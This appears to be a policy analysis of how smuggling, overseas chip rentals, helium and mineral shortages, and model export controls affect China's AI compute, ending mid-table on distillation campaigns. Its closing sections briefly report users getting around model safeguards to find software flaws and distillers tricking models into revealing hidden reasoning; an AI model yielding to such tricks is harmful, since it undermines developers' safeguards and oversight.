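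At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. Sellers are fairly easy to find because reselling restricted chips is legal in China. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of the 2024 ranges, about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, gives 120,000 chips, and a few very large sellers push the expected total higher. Epoch AI allowed for even larger sellers during the months in 2025 when the US blocked the H20, because the *Financial Times* had found one that sold almost $400 million worth of chips. It then added about a fifth for chips that users import without a dealer. The resulting median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

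Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, the median is closer to the resale figure, because both estimates have a long tail of very high values and averaging random draws from them pulls the median upwards. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. But five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in China may be the ones that left Super Micro.

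In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Smuggling added 55% to the roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents supplied by legal imports and Chinese factories. That increase equals almost six months of growth at 2.5-fold a year, with an interval of three to 11 months.

### The share that investigators find

The detection rate, the share of smuggling that becomes public, is the least certain number in the estimate of diverted chips. Known cases add up to 150,000 H100-equivalents, but the estimated total varies widely depending on the detection rate assumed.

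| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Growth this is worth to China |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 | 2 months |
| 60% | 250,000 | 2.5 months |
| 25% | 610,000 | 5 months |
| 10% | 1.5 million | 11 months |

Epoch AI's central estimate is that investigators detect about 25% of chip smuggling. This draws on studies of tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25%, and of corporate fraud, where it is 33%. Epoch AI expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because catching one regular smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments. It gives the range for the detection rate as 10% to 80% in one place and 10% to 60% in another. For the same number of detected chips, the estimated total is eight times as high at a 10% detection rate as at 80%.

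In October 2026 prosecutors charged a Californian dealer with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The alleged shipments took place mainly in 2023 and 2024, and the case is not on Epoch AI's list. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips at $7.6 million, or about $35,000 a chip if each server held eight. At that price the scheme would have moved about 8,500 H100-equivalents, adding 3% to the known total. That addition is too small to settle the detection rate, but the case shows that large shipments can stay hidden for two years.

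### Other estimates and the trade records

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, this was 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities sellers quoted implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

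*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, used the CNAS figure for 2024 and added a simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100-equivalents, from CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 480,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

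Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is more than twice as fast as the H100. The three estimates are broadly consistent, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number, Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for counting sellers, and all three depend on the same few cases. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 solely because of news of the Super Micro charges.

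Customs statistics offer a way to check the scale of smuggling without relying on indictments. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has to mislead officials in Malaysia, where the goods leave, but has less reason to hide servers from Chinese customs.

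At the prices in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If the Chinese figures include black-market mark-ups of 50% to 100%, it would buy 90,000 to 120,000. One transit country would then account for roughly an eighth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

The gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not count as exports. But the comparison misses any shipments that smugglers declared to Chinese customs as something other than servers.

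C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, found records of 50 shipments of restricted chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the gap in the Malaysian statistics.

### China's total compute and the rented share

ChinaTalk also tried to count all the compute available to Chinese companies in early 2026.

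| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The chips inside China add up to 1.8 million, close to the two million implied by its 10% share of the world's compute. Rentals are the largest item and among the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated rentals by adding up known overseas projects and multiplying the total to account for undiscovered ones.

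A second ChinaTalk article, by a colleague who had not seen this result, estimates the total from demand. It estimates that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so the services need 431,000 installed. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. The article then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, and divides 558,000 by 0.2 to get 2.8 million, compared with the first total, which it rounds to 2.7 million.

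The total depends heavily on that last step. It would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. Averaged over the year, the work needs only about 270,000 chips. If 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment, the total is 1.4 million. The near-perfect match between the two estimates is therefore probably a coincidence, and the supply count deserves more trust.

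More recent estimates put rentals at roughly a fifth to a quarter of China's compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) uses a new model to estimate about a fifth. Rented clusters tend to be larger than domestic ones, so they make up a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. IFP estimated that Chinese companies would have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with 24% rented abroad and 22% smuggled, as the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*.

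Most of the known rented chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Three sites there hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at data centres with probable Chinese tenants. These sites and others on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

Electricity figures suggest a similar scale. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If all of that 0.7 gigawatts ran AI chips, it could power roughly 500,000 H100s, or enough B200s to equal nearly 900,000 H100s.

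Chinese companies may also rent a lot of compute inside the United States. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's compute by more than 60%. The big cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and the four largest gave ChinaTalk no figures when it asked.

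A developer can train a model on rented chips far away, because the chips in a training run mainly need fast connections to one another. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, trained models there and planned to take the models home. In April, ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips were much use for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but by November it counted large rented clusters as suitable for frontier training.

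The share of the intended cut that smuggling and renting undid depends on how many chips China would have bought without controls. If it had kept the 20% to 25% share suggested by Nvidia's earlier revenue, it would have had four to five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By ChinaTalk's count, it got about 1.4 million from legal purchases and domestic production, which left a shortfall of 2.6 to 3.6 million. Smuggling offset between an eighth and a quarter of this shortfall, and renting offset about 30% to 40%, so together they undid roughly half the cut. The true share may be higher, because the estimate of four to five million is probably too high.

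Rentals were also on course to grow faster than the rest of China's compute. Before the new rule, IFP expected them to rise from one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, out of a total of 8.8 million. Losing all the rented compute would put China about seven months behind that forecast. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10% of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028.

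### Black-market prices

A control that some chips get past can still slow a programme if it makes chips expensive or stops developers from gathering them in large numbers. King thinks the limits on chip sales appear to be working overall, even though Chinese companies can rent chips freely.

Prices in 2024 gave this view little support. CNAS cites a *Financial Times* report from that September that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Two large smuggled orders on Epoch AI's list, both reported in the press that year, had mark-ups of about 30% and 100%.

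By November 2026 the mark-up was much higher. A rack of Nvidia B300 chips cost $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 abroad, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). At nearly five times the normal price, a buyer with a fixed budget gets about a fifth as many chips. If China had to buy all its chips at this price, it would eventually fall up to 20 months behind.

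But most of China's chips cost far less than that, and part of the mark-up may be temporary. HeadTopics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity*, a repost of a Reuters story, reports that traders had begun to stockpile chips because they feared an American crackdown. A high price also means only that buyers want more chips than they can get. Demand for AI has grown enormously since 2024, so prices could be high even if many chips are getting through.

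Much of the smuggled supply moves in small batches. Dealers told reporters in 2024 about orders of 200 or 300 chips, far too few to train a leading model. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases suggest that larger smuggling operations exist, but Chinese laboratories have found it easier to get large clusters by renting. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to compute abroad. Rentals therefore undermine efforts to hold back China's best models more than smuggling does.

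### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Governments have charged many people but seized few chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions. In the largest case, a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, a Taiwanese broker pleaded guilty in November 2026, and a former manager is still at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

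The Super Micro case also casts doubt on routine inspections. In August 2025 the company's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China.

In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers with B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure. According to the indictment, 74 of the servers reached China.

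Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. Its customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the total value of seizures linked to the same network at more than $25 million. At Super Micro's prices, that is about 1,400 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of the number Epoch AI estimates had reached China by the end of 2025.

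Seizures understate the effect of enforcement, because breaking up a large network also stops its future shipments. But the authorities have been slow to do this. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but the department did not blacklist the company until November 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. A week later, the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai was one it had shipped legally to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A pause like this stops diversion through those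 countries, but it also cuts off deliveries to legitimate customers.

Lack of money explains some of the slowness. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than double the $55 million that the Bureau of Industry and Security spends on enforcement in a year. The US government had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025. It plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 a year later, if Congress approves the budget.

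## Helium and critical minerals: losing inputs to chipmaking

A chip factory needs regular deliveries of gases and metals, some of which come from only one or two countries, whereas a smuggler can carry finished chips into China in a few crates. These inputs cost very little compared with the chips, but a factory that runs out of one may have to stop, so a government might hope to slow another country's AI programme by withholding them. In 2026 a war cut off about a third of the world's helium supply, though nobody was aiming at the chip industry. China has deliberately restricted exports of gallium and germanium since 2023 and of rare earths since 2025.

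### How the world lost a third of its helium

Most helium is a by-product of natural gas. Before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, Qatar supplied about a third of global helium from Ras Laffan, the world's largest natural-gas complex, and shipped it through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait closed when the war began, and Iran struck Ras Laffan in March. CBS News reports that the Qataris said they would need at least three years to bring the complex back to full operation, but the extent of the damage to its helium equipment is unknown.

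Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant quoted in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026), thinks the shortage would end almost immediately if the strait reopened. That could be true only if much of the helium equipment survived or a partial restart would be enough to end the shortage.

Taiwan depended on Qatar more than any other major buyer did. In 2025 its chipmakers got nearly 88% of their imports of rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). When the world lost a third of its helium supply, Taiwan lost nearly all of its usual supply.

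Chipmakers can't switch to a new helium seller until they have confirmed that its gas meets their requirements. Rich Brooke, a former executive at the gas company Air Liquide, says in CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* that the chip industry traditionally had only two qualified sources, Qatar and the American company Exxon. Asian chipmakers therefore turned to the United States, which by mid-July was the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). By October, American helium exports had risen 70% since the start of the war, and the spot price, which buyers pay outside long-term contracts, had tripled.

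Other governments then tightened the market further. Russia restricted its exports, and on 10 July China banned helium exports with immediate effect, as Caixin's *China Bans Helium Exports as Global Supply Crunch Hits Chipmaking Gas* (2026) reports. China has little helium of its own to sell. It imports more than 85% of what it uses, according to Trivium China's *China bans helium exports to protect domestic supply* (2026). Its commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), said the ban was meant to secure domestic supply.

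### Who went short

Gas companies rationed helium. A laboratory at the University of Chicago, which uses helium to cool the magnets in its research instruments, could get only half of what it had used the year before. Joe Sachleben of the laboratory told CBS News that he had to consider which instrument to sacrifice, because a magnet breaks if it runs out of helium. He found another supplier, but in September that one warned him it was about to run out too. The United States is the world's largest helium producer, so some of its extra exports seem to have left American users with less. Suppliers also drew on their reserves in underground salt caverns.

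Helium rationing reached at least one chipmaker, Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota, when one of its three helium suppliers limited deliveries. Polar makes chips for cars, military equipment and data centres, and 40% to 50% of its machines use helium. Its president, Surya Iyer, said the whole factory would have to shut without helium, but the factory kept running and Polar still planned to double its capacity.

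The largest memory and processor makers seem to have avoided serious trouble. SK Hynix, which makes much of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, said earlier in 2026 that it had enough helium in stock and that there was almost no chance of any effect. In November Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, said she had not heard of any company closing a plant. Both statements appear in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*

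This evidence is indirect. SK Hynix had good reason to reassure its customers, and neither statement measures output, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. A long stoppage at TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix would have been much harder to hide, since customers were waiting for everything these companies could make.

### Why the leading factories kept running

Helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip. The world produced roughly 180 million cubic metres of it a year before the war. Even at $50 per cubic metre, a deliberately high price, the whole supply would have cost $9 billion. The chip industry uses about a fifth of it, or $1.8 billion worth, and its sales in 2024 were more than $600 billion. Helium therefore cost chipmakers at most about 0.3% of their sales, and tripling the price would add at most about 0.6% of sales to their costs.

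A profitable company can absorb far larger increases. If a company's operating profit is a share m of its revenue and it spends a share s of its revenue on some input, it still breaks even when the price of that input rises to

1 + m/s

times its old level. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) gives the figures for electricity at TSMC, which has an operating margin above 50% and spent just under 3% of its 2024 revenue on power. By this formula, TSMC would break even until the price of electricity had risen about 18-fold. If helium costs it 0.3% of revenue, the price of helium could rise about 170-fold. Nvidia, which keeps 70% to 75% of its revenue after paying its suppliers, could cover part of the increase as well.

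The same formula shows why chipmakers haven't switched to another gas. Neon could replace helium in some uses, but the physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much.

Laboratories and hospitals don't have such profits, so chipmakers can outbid them. Suppose the world loses a third of its helium and chipmakers, who use 20% to 24% of the total, still get everything they need. Other users then get a little under 60% of their normal supply. The half ration in Chicago roughly fits this, although one laboratory is weak evidence and withdrawals from storage reduced the overall loss.

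If chipmakers always had first claim on helium, the world could lose about three quarters of its supply before they ran short. In practice they could withstand a smaller loss, because at first they could use only helium from a qualified source. The one remaining qualified source was Wyoming, where Exxon extracts its helium. Wyoming produces about 20% of the world's supply, roughly as much as the chip industry uses, so it was barely large enough even if chipmakers bought nearly all of its output. A breakdown there could have stopped even factories with plenty of money to spend. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) also discusses the risk of relying on one country.

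Reserves gave chipmakers time to change suppliers. South Korea said in the spring that it had enough helium through June. A four-month reserve lasts a year if a third of deliveries stop, but only four and a half months if 88% stop, as in Taiwan. Taiwan therefore needed American helium much sooner than countries with a wider range of suppliers. The US government could no longer supply helium from its own stocks because it had sold the Federal Helium Reserve in 2024.

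Recycling can make a helium reserve last longer. Hayes points out that engineers can rebuild MRI scanners to reuse their helium, and can rebuild other equipment to need less of it. Such changes take time, so they probably helped factories that made them before the war more than those that started afterwards.

### Epoch AI's prediction in April

On 10 April, six weeks into the war, Josh You wrote for Epoch AI that losing Qatar's helium was unlikely to interrupt AI chip production, even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. He expected chipmakers to outbid other users, though moving the gas might be difficult. He based this mainly on how profitable AI chips are, and described helium as well outside his expertise.

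The prediction has held up so far. South Korea's reserve should have run out at the end of June, but by November there were no reports of a major stoppage. Epoch AI did not foresee China's export ban, and Polar's rationing shows that the shortage affected some chipmakers. But the prediction was about AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, the most profitable parts of the industry, and Polar makes neither.

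The outcome confirms the argument only for a loss of about this size. If the war continues, suppliers may empty the caverns, and Asian chipmakers now depend on Wyoming much as they once depended on Qatar. High prices also do little to increase production in the short run. Most companies that extract helium are in business to sell natural gas, and new fields that contain mainly helium, such as one in Minnesota, will take years to develop. Kornbluth says the start-ups behind such projects struggle most to raise money. Investors may reasonably worry that the price will collapse when the strait reopens.

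### China's controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths

A government that deliberately withholds an input can choose who goes without it. China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium and much of its germanium, metals used in radio, power and optical components. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export both. In December 2024, the day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

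China added controls on rare earths in April 2025, as President Trump raised tariffs on most of the world. It sharply widened these controls in October and also restricted certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

| Introduced | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
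| August 2023 | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium to any country | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, and stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to US military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
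| October 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths, some diamonds and battery technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Chinese exports of gallium and germanium fell to zero in August 2023, when sellers first had to wait for licences, and then partly recovered. By autumn 2025 germanium cost several times as much outside China as it had in early 2023. AI processors are mostly silicon, so the two metals matter more for the power supplies and optical links around the processors.

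A shortage of rare earths caused more visible damage, mostly outside the chip industry. In May 2025 Ford stopped a car factory in Chicago for a week because it lacked rare-earth magnets. These magnets make up a very small part of a car's cost, but Ford could not have solved the problem by paying more, because Chinese officials had to approve each export. Chipmaking machines also contain magnets, but these last for years, so losing the supply would delay new machines long before it stopped existing ones.

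After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, China suspended its October controls and its ban on mineral exports to the US for a year. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions by only two months. Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that the two governments formalised a longer truce before their leaders met again. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that the ban on sales to the American military never lapsed.

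China has also kept adding individual companies to its export blacklist. In June 2026 it stopped dual-use exports, including rare earths, to ten American companies (Sadden, 2026). Eight of them work mainly in defence, according to SMM's *China Hits Back*. In July it did the same to 14 European organisations.

### What the controls won

Some of Beijing's gains were in the AI chip trade. When Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked the decision to an agreement on rare-earth magnets. After the Busan summit, the United States cut tariffs on Chinese goods and suspended for a year a rule extending its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The delay in blacklisting DeepSeek and ChangXin, which Reuters reported in June 2026, was also part of an effort to avoid escalation with Beijing.

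These concessions were limited. Washington kept its controls on high-bandwidth memory and refused to release Blackwell chips. In November 2026 it restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. China has therefore used its leverage over minerals to obtain older chips and postpone some new restrictions, but the controls that limit Huawei's output remain.

China has kept its mineral ban suspended despite the rental rule, which took effect on 19 November. Five days later, it announced an extension of the suspension, but only until 27 January, so it can soon reconsider. Relations may worsen before then, since Washington announced plans on 25 November for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and the wider trade truce expires on 10 January.

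A temporary suspension helps Beijing more than a permanent repeal would. American factories get their materials, so they are less eager to pay for alternatives, and China can still stop deliveries. Manufacturers have to keep buying gallium and germanium because they use them up, while China keeps every AI chip it has already received.

### How far buyers have found other sources

Buyers still depend heavily on China. It processes 91% of the world's rare earths, according to S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. It also supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, a small share that could still include things a factory can't do without.

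The US government has invested in mines and processing plants and believes it is reducing this dependence. Most analysts doubt that it is, according to World Journal's *「晶片戰爭」作者：AI供應鏈是美中下一個戰場*, a Chinese-language article on the views of Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry. The USCC, a US congressional commission, warned in *Chained to China* (2025) that such vulnerabilities can take years to remove.

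China has made the search for alternatives harder. The ten American companies it cut off in June 2026 include MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California, and USA Rare Earth, which is developing a supply chain for magnets. Denying them Chinese materials and equipment could slow the growth of a rival supply, much as American controls on chipmaking tools slow the growth of Huawei's chip supply. That month China also strengthened its system for reporting violations of its mineral controls, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*. This could make it harder to get restricted minerals through third countries.

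### Which country would lose more from retaliation

A government considering cutting off chips or materials has to weigh how the other side could retaliate. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Its study, by Daniel Carey, traces chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and models the effects of a shock in Taiwan and of economic decoupling. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used similar data in *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* to map which countries and industries depend on one another for chips.

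Such tables count indirect dependence as well as direct purchases. A Chinese factory that puts a foreign circuit board into a washing machine depends on the chips on that board, even if it never buys chips directly. China makes a large part of the world's electronics, so high exposure is not surprising.

The 2.7 ratio is useful for judging a general chip shortage but much less useful for minerals. Input-output tables measure purchases in money, so a gas or metal that costs 0.3% of sales hardly shows up in them, even if factories stop without it. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis*, which covers materials, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that the United States is disproportionately exposed to suppliers of processed inputs, especially China, and that China generally depends less on foreign suppliers, although it relies heavily on Brazil, Myanmar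 and Thailand. The two results are compatible because the United States and its allies have more power over chips and chipmaking machines, while China has more power over processed materials.

Within each economy, AI development would also be affected differently from other activities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* stresses that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain. If Taiwan stopped delivering chips for a year, the American stock of compute would barely grow, leaving it almost a year behind its previous trend. If China lost all imported chips but could still make its own, its stock would fall only about six months behind. The American stock would still be much larger than China's.

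A war would cause far greater losses than a chip shortage alone. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output, and would shrink China's economy by 11% and America's by 6.6% (Insurance Journal, 2026). China's percentage loss would be 1.7 times America's, well below Epoch AI's ratio of 2.7, but the two estimates measure different things, and neither can be used to predict which government would give way first. Beijing has already accepted a shortage for the sake of its own industry by keeping most H200s out.

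Miller expects any Chinese retaliation to go beyond rare earths. Printed circuit boards, the optical links inside AI servers and gases for Taiwan's chipmakers all pass through China at some stage. The US State Department has a plan to secure these supplies with Japan and South Korea, but it will take years and a lot of money.

Tightening controls slowly might help avoid retaliation. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown, a co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, argues for ending sales of immersion DUV machines to China, which bought about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025. The discussion considers whether a gradual, long-term restriction would be less likely to set off another rare-earths crisis. It might be, but it would also give China time to stockpile machines, as it did with high-bandwidth memory before the 2024 controls.

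### When the loss of a small input stops production

A factory stops if its reserve of an essential input runs out before it can buy more at a price it can afford. If the input is a small share of the factory's costs, the factory can pay more for it, but this helps only if a supplier is free to sell. In the helium shortage, American suppliers were free to sell, and chipmakers had richer customers than almost any other helium buyer. Ford could have paid many times the usual price for magnets, but it needed a permit to get them.

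To stop a particular factory, a supplier needs a large market share and must keep other countries from reselling the input. The cut must also outlast both the buyer's reserve and the time the buyer needs to qualify a new source. If the cut affects the whole world equally, the poorest users run out first. If a government reduced the world's helium supply to slow AI chip production, it would harm hospitals and laboratories long before it closed TSMC's factories.

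Even a complete stop has a limited effect if it is short. Suppose AI chip production stopped worldwide for three months and then returned to the level it would otherwise have reached. The world's stock of compute would be three months behind at the restart, but only about six weeks behind nine months later, assuming growth of 2.5-fold a year. A permanent 10% cut in production would also leave the stock about six weeks behind in the long run.

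A country that produces some of an input can protect its chip factories even if it imports most of it. China produces a little under 15% of the helium it uses. If its chipmakers need about a fifth of the national total, as chipmakers do worldwide, domestic helium could cover up to three quarters of their needs, provided that it is pure enough and other users go without. In the worst case, a complete loss of imported helium would cut Chinese chip production by about a quarter. If China's AI programme relied entirely on Chinese chips and would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, this would set it back by roughly four months.

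## Cutting off models and training data

A rival needs a continuing supply of helium and gallium, but it needs to obtain a trained model or a collection of text only once. A government can therefore withhold only what the rival doesn't have yet: access to models that run on someone else's servers, later versions of those models, and new data.

### Company bans and the grey market

American developers sell online access to their leading models and began refusing Chinese customers before any government required it. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

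Many people in China use the models anyway. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market of resellers who supply accounts, identities and local payment. Their customers include professors, students and programmers as well as AI companies, and some pay 70% to 90% less than the official price.

Restricted models are cheaper in China than in the United States, which is a bad sign for the bans, because a shortage should raise prices, as it has for smuggled chips. The comparison is slightly unfair, since resellers keep prices down by using up free trial credits, selling records of their customers' conversations and sometimes passing off a weaker model as Claude. But the bans do very little harm to a buyer who can get the genuine model for close to the official price.

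### Export controls on models, June to November 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that another American company had warned officials that users could get around the models' safeguards to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

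Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners, but only for Mythos. On 30 June it withdrew all the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the controls lasted 18 days.

A Chinese laboratory that relied on these models every day lost at most 18 days of work with them, and American users lost nearly the same, so the order did nothing to create a lead. Uren thinks such controls probably would have stopped Chinese companies from copying the models, but only because hardly anyone could use them. *Sovereign by necessity* points out that businesses and government users in allied countries also lost access, without warning or contractual remedy, which gives them a reason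 to look for models that Washington can't switch off.

It is also unclear whether the US government could do this again. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not have that power now. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

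The government never enforced an older control on models, which was part of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, as well as chips. Two days before companies had to comply, officials were told not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The chip rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight, but this had no practical effect.

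Even if officials had enforced the control, it would have covered few models. It exempted open-weight models and, as the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain, any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The best open-weight model is now only about three months behind the best closed models on sale, so the control would cover little beyond the latest releases.

### How distillation works and how much of it there is

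To distil a model, a developer gives it many tasks and saves the answers as training material. The term originally referred more narrowly to training a weaker model to learn the probability that a stronger one gave to every possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies don't reveal those probabilities to people who rent their models, so outsiders have to learn from the finished text.

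Distillation is common and mostly uncontroversial. American laboratories use it to make smaller versions of their own models. They object when a competitor secretly distils their models on a large scale through false accounts. Such competitors most want the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The laboratories now hide or summarise this reasoning, and distillers try to trick the models into revealing it.

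Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. It named three Chinese laboratories in February 2026. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, disclosed in February | Exchanges with Claude, disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
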